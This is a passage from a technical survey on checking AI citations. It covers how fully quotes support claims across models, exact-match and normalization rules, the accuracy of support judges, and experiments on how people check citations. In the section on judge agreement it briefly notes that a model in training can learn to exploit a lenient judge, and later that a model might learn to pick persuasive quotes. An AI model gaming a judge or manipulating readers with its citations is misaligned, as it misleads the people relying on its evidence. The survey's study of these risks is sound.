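- **Association stated as cause (0.4%).** The quote reports that two things occur together, and the claim says that one produces the other.

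It is important to distinguish a claim that adds a point to the quote from one that exaggerates a point already in it. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes partial evidence from overgeneralization in scientific papers, such as citing a finding about Twitter to support a claim about all social media. The distinction can be subtle. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) counts changing a result from the past tense to the present as broadening it, because the past tense refers to a particular sample.

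The clinical test may undercount exaggeration. Suppose a guideline recommends a drug only for patients with diabetes, and the model leaves that condition out of both the quote and the claim. The judge never sees the full sentence, so it finds that the claim matches the quote. GopherCite's reward model could not detect such omissions either, for the same reason. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* showed that model judges are also lenient towards exaggerated claims.

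Longer claims contain more points, so a short quote is more likely to miss one. For Claude Opus 5, the quotes fully supported 59.3% of cited claims under 25 words, 42.6% of those with 25 to 34 words, and 28.1% of those with 35 or more. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 81.0%, 76.4% and 72.1%. Opus wrote more long claims, but this explains only a small part of the gap between the models. If it had written short, medium and long claims in the same proportions as GPT-5.4, about 45% of its cited claims would have been fully supported, compared with GPT-5.4's 76.9%.

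The next table includes only claims with a genuine quote. Its fifth column gives the amount quoted, which is the total length of the quotes divided by the total length of the claims.

| Model | Average claim (characters) | Quotes per claim | Average quote (characters) | Quoted text per character of claim | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 165 | 1.18 | 195 | 1.39 | 79.0% |
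| GPT-5.4 | 197 | 1.74 | 150 | 1.33 | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 181 | 1.11 | 194 | 1.19 | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 242 | 1.62 | 176 | 1.18 | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 273 | 1.12 | 195 | 0.80 | 38.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 231 | 1.28 | 161 | 0.89 | 33.8% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 quoted less text than they wrote in their claims, which may partly explain their low scores. But Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash quoted almost the same amount relative to the length of their claims, and Gemini's supported share was nearly twice Opus's. Which words a model quotes and what it puts in the claim must therefore matter as well as how much it quotes.

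### How reliable the figures are

The support judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two of the study's authors labeled 70 pairs of claims and quotes without seeing its verdicts. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86 and 0.81, and their agreement with each other was 0.85. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two raters always agree.

Where the annotators disagreed with the judge, they were always more lenient. Both accepted every claim that the judge rated fully supported, and they also rated four or five of its 30 partly supported claims as fully supported. If that rate held for Claude Opus 5, its supported share would be about 45% to 47% instead of 37.1%. The sample is too small to be conclusive, and another judge, Grok 4.3, was stricter than DeepSeek, rating only 29.6% of Opus's cited claims and 65.9% of GPT-5 mini's as fully supported. The exact percentages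 depend on the judge, but both judges found a wide gap between these two models.

Zhang and colleagues also ran every model twice more. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2% in the repeat runs, so the headline 37.1% was the worst of its three results. GPT-5 mini ranged from 78.3% to 81.8%.

Each question came from a guideline section that contained the answer, so the test was easier than real use in that respect, and the results might be worse for questions that the guidelines don't answer. The questions were also synthetic, although two clinical professionals reviewed an earlier set of 135, and one approved all of them while the other suggested rewording five. DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the sections, filtered the claims, judged the support and searched for missing evidence, and it was also one of the fourteen models tested. The other judges' results showed no sign that it favored itself, but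 those judges did not repeat the earlier stages. The study measured support, not medical correctness, so a claim with an incomplete quote can still be correct.

### Four ways to close the gap

The aspirin claim needs a second quote that gives the starting date. A system can look for such gaps by splitting each sentence into single facts and checking each one against the cited text. Guan's summarizer does this, then tries to repair any sentence with a gap or drops it. In the clinical test, DeepSeek searched the sections again and found missing evidence for 92% of the Opus claims it tried.

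Asking for another quote requires another model call for each incomplete claim, and the reader has to combine the pieces. Claude Opus 5 already showed about 285 characters of quotes per cited claim, and one more quote of average length would bring that to about 460. Asking for more quotes also doesn't guarantee better ones, since GPT-5 mini did best with fewer quotes per claim than Opus used.

The original prompt asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage", which may partly explain why quotes left parts of claims unsupported. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that asked for a passage supporting every point of the claim. Quotes became 27% longer on average, and the share of cited claims that were fully supported rose for all fourteen models, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. The share of all claims that were fully supported rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and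 from 78.3% to 88.6% for GPT-5 mini. Part of Opus's gain may be due to chance, because the comparison uses its worst run.

Longer quotes take longer to read and give the model more chances to miscopy. Under the new prompt, the share of claims with a genuine quote fell from 99.1% to 94.7% for GPT-5 mini and from 36.3% to 21.1% for GPT-4.1 mini. The share of GPT-4.1 mini's claims that were supported also fell, from 13.2% to 8.3%. A longer quote also can't include a fact from another section without including everything in between.

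The model could split the aspirin sentence into one claim about counseling and another about the starting date, each with its own quote. But each claim has to make sense alone and, by the criteria in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), mean the same in isolation as in context. "It should start at 12 weeks" doesn't meet these requirements until the model adds the drug, the dose and the purpose, which makes the answer longer and more repetitive. The model can also get the added details wrong.

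Splitting also changes the score without adding evidence. The aspirin claim fails as a single sentence. Splitting it into two sentences, one of which passes, raises the supported share from 0% to 50%, even though the reader still has no evidence for the 12 weeks. But the reader can now see which half is unsupported.

A model can make a claim match its quote by removing the unsupported part or softening the wording. In the aspirin example, it would drop the starting date, which a clinician may well need. ReClaim showed the same loss of information on a larger scale, with better-supported claims but fewer of the expected facts in its answers.

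Asking a model to be careful can also make it more cautious than the evidence warrants. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the original claims and retracted 7.9%. Two PhD students compared its revisions with the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. Readers in a small study found the revised text harder to follow. When asked to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warranted, the model added fewer of these qualifications than when asked for scientific accuracy. The first instruction may also suit systems that cite sources, although Liao and colleagues did not test any.

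If a claim adds a point that its quote doesn't support, the system should look for more evidence before weakening the claim, because the source often contains it. If the claim exaggerates the quote, another quote will rarely help, and the system has to change the wording. Of the 399 claims that Claude Opus 5's quotes partly supported, 345 added a point and 54 exaggerated.

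## Checking citations by program

A program can catch many bad citations before anyone reads the answer. It should check whether the source exists, then whether the quoted words occur in it, and then whether the text supports the claim. The first two checks are simple lookups. The third needs a support judge, which is slower, costs more and makes mistakes. This order saves work because the program can skip the support check when a quote is invented.

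| Citation unit | Does the source exist? | Do the quoted words occur in it? | Does the text support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | The program looks up the link or title | Nothing to compare | The judge has to read or search the whole document |
| Passage | The program looks up the passage number | Nothing to compare | The judge reads the passage |
| Sentence | The program looks up the sentence number | Nothing to compare | The judge reads the sentence, which may lack context |
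| Verbatim quote | The program looks up the named source | The program searches the source for the quote | The judge reads the quote, which may lack context |

Only verbatim quotes allow an exact-match check, in which a program tests whether the quote occurs word for word in the named source. When a model cites by number, the software supplies the text, so the wording is always right, but a wrong number goes undetected. If the model writes 21 instead of 12, the citation still points to a real sentence. If the model also has to copy out the quote, the words from sentence 12 won't match sentence 21, and the program detects the error.

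A system that forces every quote to match, as GopherCite does, loses this benefit because passing the check then doesn't show whether the model found the right passage.

An existence check proves very little by itself. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, took a long report with 624 citations to web pages and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. A citation passed the existence check if the web server returned status code 200, meaning it found a page. The check passed 98.4% of the citations, but only 18.4% of the pages supported their claims. Some servers also return 200 with a page that reads "not found", and a page can change after the model reads it. A system should therefore save the text the model received and run the other checks on that copy.

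In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real and got the reply that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. A check that a source exists has to use a record independent of the model that wrote the citation.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court cases about AI-invented material. Its categories include invented decisions, false quotes and misrepresented real decisions, which correspond closely to the three checks. A false quote from a real decision is easy to miss because looking up the decision confirms that it exists. The database covers only filings that a court noticed, so it can't show how often models invent quotes.

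### Exact matching and its false alarms

The simplest exact-match check searches the source for the quote as a string of characters. A failure doesn't prove that the model invented the quote, because the check also fails when the two texts differ in formatting or the program searches the wrong text.

*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens while testing whether models would help professionals break their codes of ethics. A model judge read each answer and, when it found a violation, copied out the words that broke the rule. The judge quoted a model's answer rather than a cited source, but the check works the same way.

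| Result of the search | Quotes | Share of 1,343 |
|---|---|---|
| Found exactly | 837 | 62.3% |
| Found after ignoring formatting | 288 | 21.4% |
| Found only in shortened or reordered form | 133 | 9.9% |
| Not found | 85 | 6.3% |

The formatting failures arose because the judge left out symbols, such as asterisks, that mark bold text and headings. Of the 506 quotes the strict check rejected, 57% had the right words and only 17% were absent altogether.

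The lenient version of the check accepted 93.7%, including the 133 quotes that the judge had shortened or reordered. A check that ignores formatting but requires the same words in the same order would have accepted 83.8%. The choice of matching rule moves the result by more than 30 percentage points, so a reported share of "verified quotes" means little unless the developer also states the rule.

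In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, Wang (2026) used a language model to build a database of tropical plants and animals. The model extracted facts, such as a plant's minimum temperature, from Chinese descriptions of about 410,000 species and attached a short quote to nearly every fact. A program later searched the descriptions for the 5,427,588 quotes and found 90.12% of them.

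Every quote had already passed a similar check before entering the database, so the remaining 9.88% does not measure how often quotes were invented. That earlier check removed about a million candidate facts. Up to 246,041 of the 536,231 later failures were quotes from a separate summary field that the program didn't search. Others failed because the database stored a backslash before each quotation mark, though Wang gives no count of these.

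The database also shows two limits of a successful match. Its quotes averaged 17 characters, and a very short string can occur in a text by chance or in an unrelated context. Another language model had written the descriptions, so a quote could match perfectly and still repeat that model's mistake. Wang read 100 of the records and judged that every quote supported its fact, but the sample left out safety-critical facts such as toxicity, and nobody else rated it.

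### Normalizing the text

Normalization removes differences in form before the program compares the quote with the source. A procedure that would prevent the false alarms above, and others common with web pages and PDFs, has seven steps:

1. Load the saved copy of everything the model received, including tables, captions and summary fields.
2. Turn codes back into characters, so that `\"` becomes a quotation mark and `&amp;` becomes "&".
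3. Remove markup, such as the asterisks around bold text, and the source's own reference markers.
4. Give variants of a character a single form. This covers curly and straight quotation marks, long and short dashes, and ordinary and non-breaking spaces.
5. Rejoin words that a PDF splits with a hyphen at the end of a line, and reduce each run of spaces and line breaks to one space.
6. Ignore capitalization.
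7. Search for the whole quote. If the program finds it, show the reader the original text from the source instead of the model's copy.

The program applies steps 2 to 6 to both the quote and the source. It should keep every word, digit, decimal point, minus sign and percent sign, because removing any of these can change the meaning.

Looser rules accept altered quotes. Suppose the source reads: "The drug reduced mortality by 1.5% in adults, but not in children under 12." Each rule in the table accepts a quote that misrepresents this sentence.

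| Rule | Altered quote that passes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore all punctuation | "The drug reduced mortality by 15% in adults" | "1.5%" and "15%" both become "15" |
| Accept 95% similarity | "The drug reduced mortality by 7.5% in adults, but not in children under 12." | Only one of 75 characters differs |
| Ignore word order | "The drug reduced mortality by 1.5% in children under 12, but not in adults." | The same 14 words occur in both |
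| Ignore common words | "The drug reduced mortality by 1.5% in adults, and in children under 12." | Lists of common words often include "but", "not" and "and" |
| Allow an ellipsis | "The drug reduced mortality … in children under 12." | Both fragments occur in the right order |

The program in the clinical test allowed ellipses and would have accepted the last of these quotes, because both fragments are longer than its ten-character minimum. A safer rule is to show the reader the omitted words whenever a quote contains an ellipsis.

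The program can still use a similarity score to find the text that the model was probably copying and correct the quote, as FullCite does. The support judge must then read the source's wording, because the claim may depend on the word that the model changed. If the source contains nothing similar, the quote should fail, and the system can prompt the model for another.

### Checking the numbers in a quote

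A genuine quote may lack the figure it is meant to support. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule against this to a system that checks financial answers. A model reads the question, the company filings and the answer. For each number in the calculation, it gives a verbatim quote and records the period, unit and company. A program discards the quote if it doesn't occur in the filings or doesn't contain the number. If required evidence is then missing, the system abstains instead of accepting the answer.

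The rule applies to the inputs of a calculation, not to its result. In the earlier *Lord of the Rings* example, the total of 558 minutes doesn't appear in the source. A program would look for 178, 179 and 201 in the quotes, and a separate step would add them up. The program also needs to normalize numbers, since an answer may give "$20 billion" where the filing has 20,000 in a table headed "millions".

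A quote can contain the right number but come from the wrong place. In one faulty answer that Guan and colleagues examined, a model compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024, and both figures could pass the number rule. FinVerify therefore also compares periods, units and companies, but it relies on a model to record them correctly.

Guan and colleagues compared the whole FinVerify system with a model judge on 357 answers to multi-step financial questions, but did not measure the effect of the number rule separately. Of the answers FinVerify accepted, 76.7% were correct, compared with 56.4% of those the judge accepted. But FinVerify abstained on 67 answers and rejected 65 correct ones, while the judge rejected 12 correct ones. The comparison favors FinVerify because it could read filing tables that the judge did not have.

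The errors followed a different pattern on FinQA and TAT-QA, two sets of simpler calculations where the evidence was a short text and a table. The model judge wrongly rejected 333 correct answers in one set and 338 in the other, while FinVerify wrongly rejected 46 and 13. The judge and the model inside FinVerify were both Claude Haiku 4.5. These results suggest using a program that repeats the calculation, rather than a model judge, to check claims that depend on arithmetic.

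### How much text the support judge reads

Some support judges are general language models that follow written instructions. Others are natural language inference (NLI) models, which are smaller and trained to decide whether one statement follows from another. A cited text that is too short may leave out information needed to support the claim, and a judge may overlook the relevant sentence in a very long one.

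The best-known evidence that length matters comes from *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), which tested whether NLI models could detect news summaries that contradicted their articles or added to them. These models had been trained mainly on pairs of single sentences, and one of them did little better than chance on whole articles. SummaC instead splits both texts into sentences, scores every pairing, keeps the best score for each summary sentence and averages the results. In one example, a summary's three sentences had best scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The average is 0.67, and the 0.04 shows which sentence lacks support. When the model was given both texts whole, it scored the summary 0.91 and did not detect the unsupported sentence.

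Accuracy rose from 56.4% with whole texts to 73.5% when the article was split into blocks of two sentences and the summary into single sentences. Guessing would score 50%. A trained scoring step contributed part of the rise; without it, accuracy was 71.2%. The next table also leaves that step out and always splits the summary into sentences, so only the article's units change. MNLI and VitaminC are two collections of training examples.

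| Article split into | Model trained on MNLI | Model trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (whole article) | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraphs | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Blocks of two sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Single sentences | 70.3% | 72.1% |

With the extra training data, the model did about as well on whole articles as on single sentences. The large gain from splitting therefore mostly made up for a weakness in one model's training, and it doesn't show that judges in general need short evidence.

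Splitting can also separate facts that a claim combines. In *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) used shared words to estimate how many source sentences each summary sentence draws on. In four collections, 18% to 48% of summary sentences drew on more than one. In at least half of those cases, the source sentences did not fit within a window of five sentences, so many ordinary paragraphs would not contain all the evidence.

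Their method, InFusE, varies how much source text it compares with each claim. It ranks the source sentences by how well they match the claim and adds them one at a time. After each addition, the NLI model estimates the probability that the text neither supports nor contradicts the claim, and InFusE stops when this probability no longer falls. It also splits long summary sentences into simpler statements. InFusE had the best overall results on the two benchmarks in the study.

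The right length for a citation also depends on what the developer wants to know. A judge that reads only the quote tests whether the quote gives the reader enough evidence. A judge that reads the surrounding passage may accept a claim because of words the reader doesn't see, but it can also detect when the next sentence retracts the quoted one. A system can run both tests and treat the results separately.

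### How well judges agree with people

The largest comparison comes from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), human assessors and GPT-4o judged nearly 11,000 pairs of an answer sentence and a cited passage, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, as full, partial or no support. They agreed on 56% of pairs when the assessors worked alone, and on 72% for another set of topics where the assessors saw GPT-4o's verdict first. Some of that increase may be due to assessors accepting the verdict they were shown.

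GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors, finding no support in 18% of pairs, compared with 35% when the assessors worked alone. But when another person judged 537 of the disagreements afresh, they agreed with GPT-4o in about half and with the original assessor in about a third. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes missed a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, or relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a claim, or found partial support in a passage that only had a similar theme.

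A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o more than the person who reviewed the disagreements did. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, because two models can share a bias.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) also found a judge too lenient. Fifteen researchers checked 80 claims from AI-written research reports against excerpts from the cited papers. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with them 69% of the time on whether the excerpts fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers did not, but there were only about 25 disagreements. The researchers also often found the claims from one tool, Elicit, confusing, and agreement rose to 75% when that tool was excluded. Such leniency is a particular risk in training, where a model can learn to exploit it.

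The eight judges in Leung and colleagues' test more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting citations that supported their claims. The judges read the web page behind each citation, and a person reviewed all the labels used to score them. They caught between about 86% and nearly 100% of the planted errors, depending on the type of error, but rejected between 18% and 47% of the supporting citations. F1, which here measures how well a judge identifies supported citations, ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, and the differences were too small to rank the judges. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, and price did not predict accuracy.

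Two judges with similar F1 scores can behave very differently. The middle columns of the table give counts for two such judges, calculated from the published rates. The last two columns apply the same rates to 1,000 citations, of which 800 are good.

| Judge | F1 | Good citations accepted (of 115) | Bad citations accepted (of 509) | Bad accepted per 1,000 | Good rejected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
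| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 94 | 71 | 28 | 146 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 61 | 12 | 5 | 376 |

GPT-OSS-120B would let through almost no bad citations, but it would reject nearly half of the good ones. That may be acceptable if a rejection only makes the writing model look for better evidence, but not if it deletes the claim. The real rates could differ, since the benchmark is a single report full of deliberate errors.

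None of these three studies varied the length of the evidence. One used passages, one excerpts and one web pages, but they also used different models, claims and standards, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of length.

In the Johns Hopkins study of chunk sizes, the judge's agreement with the researchers was seven percentage points lower on long chunks than on short ones. The researchers labeled only 200 statements across all the sizes, so this gap could easily be due to chance. It is also much smaller than the gap between whole articles and short blocks for the MNLI model of 2021.

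A developer can test whether a judge uses the evidence by swapping it for other evidence. Anichkov and colleagues did this with 300 cases in which their judge had found that an answer broke a professional rule. When they replaced the rule with one from another profession's code, 91.3% of the verdicts changed to "not violated". When they used another rule from the same code, only 68.7% changed, partly because some of the replacement rules also applied to the answer.

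The equivalent test for a support judge replaces the cited text with text from an unrelated document, and then with another piece of the same document. If the judge still classifies the claim as supported when given unrelated text, its verdict is probably based on information from its training or on how plausible the claim sounds. Running the test with a sentence, a passage and a whole document would also show how the length of the evidence affects that judge.

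## Checking citations by eye: time, accuracy and trust

People checking citations do the same job as a support judge, but they get tired, run short of time and may stop reading once the evidence looks good enough. Experiments have measured how quickly people check, how often they reach the right verdict and how much they trust the answer. Improving one of these can worsen another. In one experiment, highlighting the evidence made people about a quarter faster, but they accepted more wrong answers. Few studies measured more than one of these, and hardly any changed only the size of the cited text. As a result, there is less evidence than one might expect that small citation units help readers.

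### Answers that stay close to the source are quicker to check

Worledge and colleagues timed people checking answers that ranged from pure extracts to free writing. They used 480 questions from four sets: ordinary Google searches, similar searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that combine facts from several sources, and requests for medical advice. They compared five kinds of answer:

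- **Extracts** are source passages of about 1,000 characters, listed like search results.
- **Quoted answers** join word-for-word quotes with a few words of the model's own.
- **Paraphrased answers** reword the quotes without adding or removing information.
- **Entailed answers** can leave things out and draw conclusions, but they add nothing that the quotes don't support.
- **Abstractive answers** can also include claims with no source.

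One question was whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, came from the same country. The quoted answer gave four statements about the films and their directors, but no yes or no. The paraphrased answer reworded them and didn't answer the question either. The entailed answer began with "No" and explained in one sentence that one director was Argentine and the other British.

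The entailed answer is the most useful of the three, but the reader has to connect several quotes to check it. It also omits one of the four quotes, the one that describes the first director as Argentine. A hurried reader could miss the omission because one of the cited quotes calls the *film* Argentine, and could take that as proof of the director's nationality.

GPT-4 wrote the quoted answers first and then rewrote them as paraphrased, entailed and abstractive answers, so all four kinds drew on the same short quotes. Worledge and colleagues tested two other systems. In one, GPT-4 answered from memory and Google's Vertex tool added citations afterwards. The other was Google's Gemini app as it was in August and September 2024.

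Thirty-one paid annotators took part, and 14 of them returned about a month later to judge the two additional systems. For each cited sentence, the annotators saw the quotes highlighted in the surrounding passages and decided whether the sources supported everything in the sentence, while a timer recorded how long they took. Worledge and colleagues divided each time by the same annotator's average for quoted answers to correct for differences in reading speed.

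Paraphrasing the quotes raised checking time by more than 40%, although the information was the same. Answers GPT-4 wrote from memory took up to three times as long to check as quoted answers. Perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200% from the extracts to the freest answers. The ratings ran from 1 to 3, so a 200% rise would take the average from the lowest possible score to the highest. The percentage may therefore refer to a rescaled score.

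The next table leaves out the extracts, which are their own citations. Its last two columns use the published counts of sentences that lacked full support.

| Kind of answer | Words per answer | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences fully supported | Sentences cited but not fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 90% | 3% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 89% | 8% |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 85% | 12% |
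| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 76% | 14% |
| GPT-4 from memory, citations added by Vertex | 34 | 3.14 | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini | 48 | 1.00 | 17% | 13% |

Much of the threefold increase in checking time probably came from the number of citations. GPT-4's answers from memory had 3.14 citations per cited sentence, so the time per citation was only slightly longer than for quoted answers. But paraphrased answers had only 12% more citations per sentence and took over 40% longer to check, which the number of citations can't explain. Gemini's answers had only one citation per sentence, and their sentences still took longer to check than any of the four kinds built from the same quotes. Checking time also increased when only fully supported sentences were counted, so bad citations were not the main cause.

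The last column of the table gives the share of sentences with inadequate citations. These errors are the hardest to notice because a reader has to check the source to find them, whereas a missing citation is visible in the answer itself. They made up 3% of the sentences in quoted answers and 12% in entailed answers, which therefore took longer to check.

Entailed answers were shorter, averaging 33 words against 57 for quoted answers, but where every sentence had a citation, a whole entailed answer took about as long to check as a quoted one, or longer.

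The experiment mainly varied the wording of the answer, not the size of the cited unit. It shows that an answer can cite short, exact quotes and still be slow to check if it paraphrases them. To make checking quicker, a developer may therefore gain as much from putting the quote in the answer as from shortening the citation.

The advantage of quoted answers also depends on a guarantee that the quotes are exact. Annotators were told in their instructions that every quote was word for word, so they only had to consider whether it was used in context. A system can promise this only if a program has checked that each quote exactly matches the source. Even an exact quote can mislead. The instructions included an example answer about lithium that described how factories isolate the metal, then quoted a sentence beginning "These uses consume more than three-quarters" of production. In the source,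 "these uses" were products such as batteries and heat-resistant glass.

Worledge and colleagues measured how long the annotators took but not whether their verdicts were right. They acknowledge that they did not test whether citations help people detect false claims. The models in the study are outdated, and newer ones probably cite better. However, the extra work of comparing a reworded sentence with its source is unlikely to have changed much.

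### Timing people on shorter citations

The test by Slobodkin and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer to varying the citation unit. Annotators took roughly half as long to check text when its citations pointed to short stretches of the sources rather than to whole documents.

The time saved was much smaller than the reduction in cited text:

| Task | Cited text per sentence (tokens) | Reduction in cited text | Reduction in checking time |
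|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 844 → 75 | 91% | 53% |
| Answers to questions | 2,153 → 48 | 98% | 41% |

This suggests that the annotators did not read the long citations in full. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, 2,153 tokens would take more than six minutes, but they needed only 59 seconds. They must have skimmed the documents, searched for key words or relied on what they remembered from checking an earlier sentence. Short citations therefore replace skimming more than careful reading, and their main benefit may be that people miss less. The checking times don't measure missed errors, but there is some reason to expect this benefit, since assessors in the TREC evaluation sometimes overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage.

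The two systems also differed in more than citation size. They wrote different answers, and one chose its evidence before writing while the other cited as it wrote. So some of the time saved may come from simpler sentences or a closer match between the answer and the source.

No published experiment seems to have changed only the size of the cited text and timed people as they checked it. Such an experiment would take one set of finished answers, attach the same evidence as a document, a passage, a sentence or a quote, and include some claims that the evidence doesn't support. It would record both the time and the verdict, because people might check faster but miss more errors. Single-sentence citations could even slow readers down if a model gives many of them and few are relevant, as often happened in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*

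### Highlighting made people faster but less critical

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) measured both how quickly and how accurately readers judged answers. The method has a model repeat the question with its key facts marked, then write an answer that marks the phrases based on those facts. The reader sees each fact and the matching phrase in the same color. These pointers often lead to only a few words, but those words are in the question rather than in an outside source.

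The experiment used 120 answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them correct. Nguyen and colleagues made a second version of each answer by removing only the highlights, which makes this the cleanest comparison of the studies discussed here. They randomly assigned 63 students to one version or the other. Each student judged ten answers, either per question type or in total, with at most two minutes for each answer.

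| Measure | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
| Correct judgments when the model was right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Correct judgments when the model was wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |

The students were 24% faster with highlights, but they also accepted more answers. Acceptance rose by 6 percentage points for right answers and by 17 points for wrong ones, from 28% to 45%. Because it rose more for wrong answers, the students became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more willing to accept answers.

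The 6-point gain could be chance. If the published margins are standard deviations across students and the groups were about equal in size, the gain is less than one standard error, while the 17-point loss is about 2.6 and unlikely to be chance.

Whether highlighting improves judgment overall depends on how often the model is right. If *p* is the share of right answers, highlighting increases the number of correct judgments when

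5.7 × *p* > 17.4 × (1 − *p*)

which means when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues also expect an overall benefit in practice, because models are usually right more often than wrong.

But overall accuracy can improve even as users miss more of the errors that citations are supposed to expose. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. At the rates in the experiment, highlights would raise the number of answers users judge correctly from 782 to 815, but they would also raise the number of wrong answers users accept from 28 to 45. A developer of a trivia app might welcome that trade, but a hospital probably would not.

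The highlights show that an answer uses facts from the question, but not that it uses them correctly. A model can take the right two numbers and add them when it should have divided. The matching colors may then make the answer look as if someone has already checked it. Citations carry a similar risk when a genuine quote supports most of a claim but not all, as happened with many claims in the clinical test. The risk would be greater if a model learned to choose quotes that persuade readers.

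Links to outside sources may affect people differently. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could check reduced their reliance on wrong answers. The highlights in the HoT experiment are in some ways more like an explanation than a source, because they show how the answer relates to the question without adding new evidence.

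### Trust can change without changing what people do

Trust is easier to measure than correct judgment because researchers can ask people about it. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 30 urologists compared two chatbots, ChatGPT and UroBot, on ten cancer cases. UroBot retrieved text from medical sources and displayed a preview of it beside each reference.

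| Measure | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 73% | 50% |
| Source attribution | 74% | 30% |
| Verifiability of sources | 84% | 35% |

The urologists also consistently trusted UroBot more. Its references led to the right subsection and page of a guideline, while 83% of ChatGPT's citations lacked a specific section and 28% were outdated or pointed to sources that did not exist. This fits the view that clinicians value precise citations, but the trial compared two complete systems. UroBot also gave better recommendations, which would be a good reason to trust it regardless of its citations. Since UroBot scored only 73% for correctness, the urologists may have trusted some wrong recommendations.

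In the PaperTrail experiment, more detailed evidence reduced trust. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked 26 NASA researchers to edit two drafts of about 300 words that a model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. The researchers could question a chatbot about the papers, using a different interface for each draft. In the simpler interface, they clicked on a sentence in the chatbot's answer to see the exact source text. PaperTrail, the other interface, split the answer and the papers into single claims. It showed which of the answer's claims matched a paper, which lacked support, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer had left out.

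| Measure | Simpler interface | PaperTrail | Could the difference be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Unlikely (p = 0.015) |
| Similarity of the edited text to the draft (1 = no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 | Yes (p = 0.31) |
| Confidence in their own edits and text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | Yes (p = 0.53) |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 | Unlikely (p = 0.026) |

The researchers trusted the model less with PaperTrail than with the simpler interface, but edited its drafts about as much. With the simpler interface, those who trusted the model more tended to change less of the text (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, the correlation was only 0.06.

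Time pressure is a likely reason. The instructions suggested 20 minutes per task, and answers to new questions took about 90 seconds, though answers to prepared questions appeared immediately. More than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." PaperTrail's crowded screen may also have left participants with less attention for editing. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had excluded 12 other people from the results, some because delays had kept them from using the evidence.

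The evidence may still have been useful. The experiment's editing measure counts changed words, so someone who checked a sentence carefully and found it correct would get the same score as someone who never looked. It also doesn't record whether the edits fixed mistakes. With 26 participants, a modest difference in editing could have gone undetected. Both interfaces showed source text, so the experiment tested the claim-by-claim breakdown rather than citations in general.

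Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) obtained better results with a similar idea in *Attribution Gradients*. In their interface, a reader clicks on a cited sentence, picks one of its claims, and sees how many excerpts support or contradict that claim. The reader can then open an excerpt in the original paper, with an explanation beside it. If the excerpt relies on another paper, the reader can often open the evidence from that paper too.

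Fifteen graduate and medical students each spent ten minutes examining one claim with this interface and ten minutes examining another with ChatDOC, a tool for asking questions about papers. Both gave access to the same sources. Afterwards, the students rewrote each claim from memory to match the evidence, and an outside expert graded the rewritten claims without knowing which tool they had used. Faithfulness to the evidence averaged 4.00 with the stepwise interface versus 2.87 with ChatDOC, and factual correctness averaged 4.13 versus 3.07.

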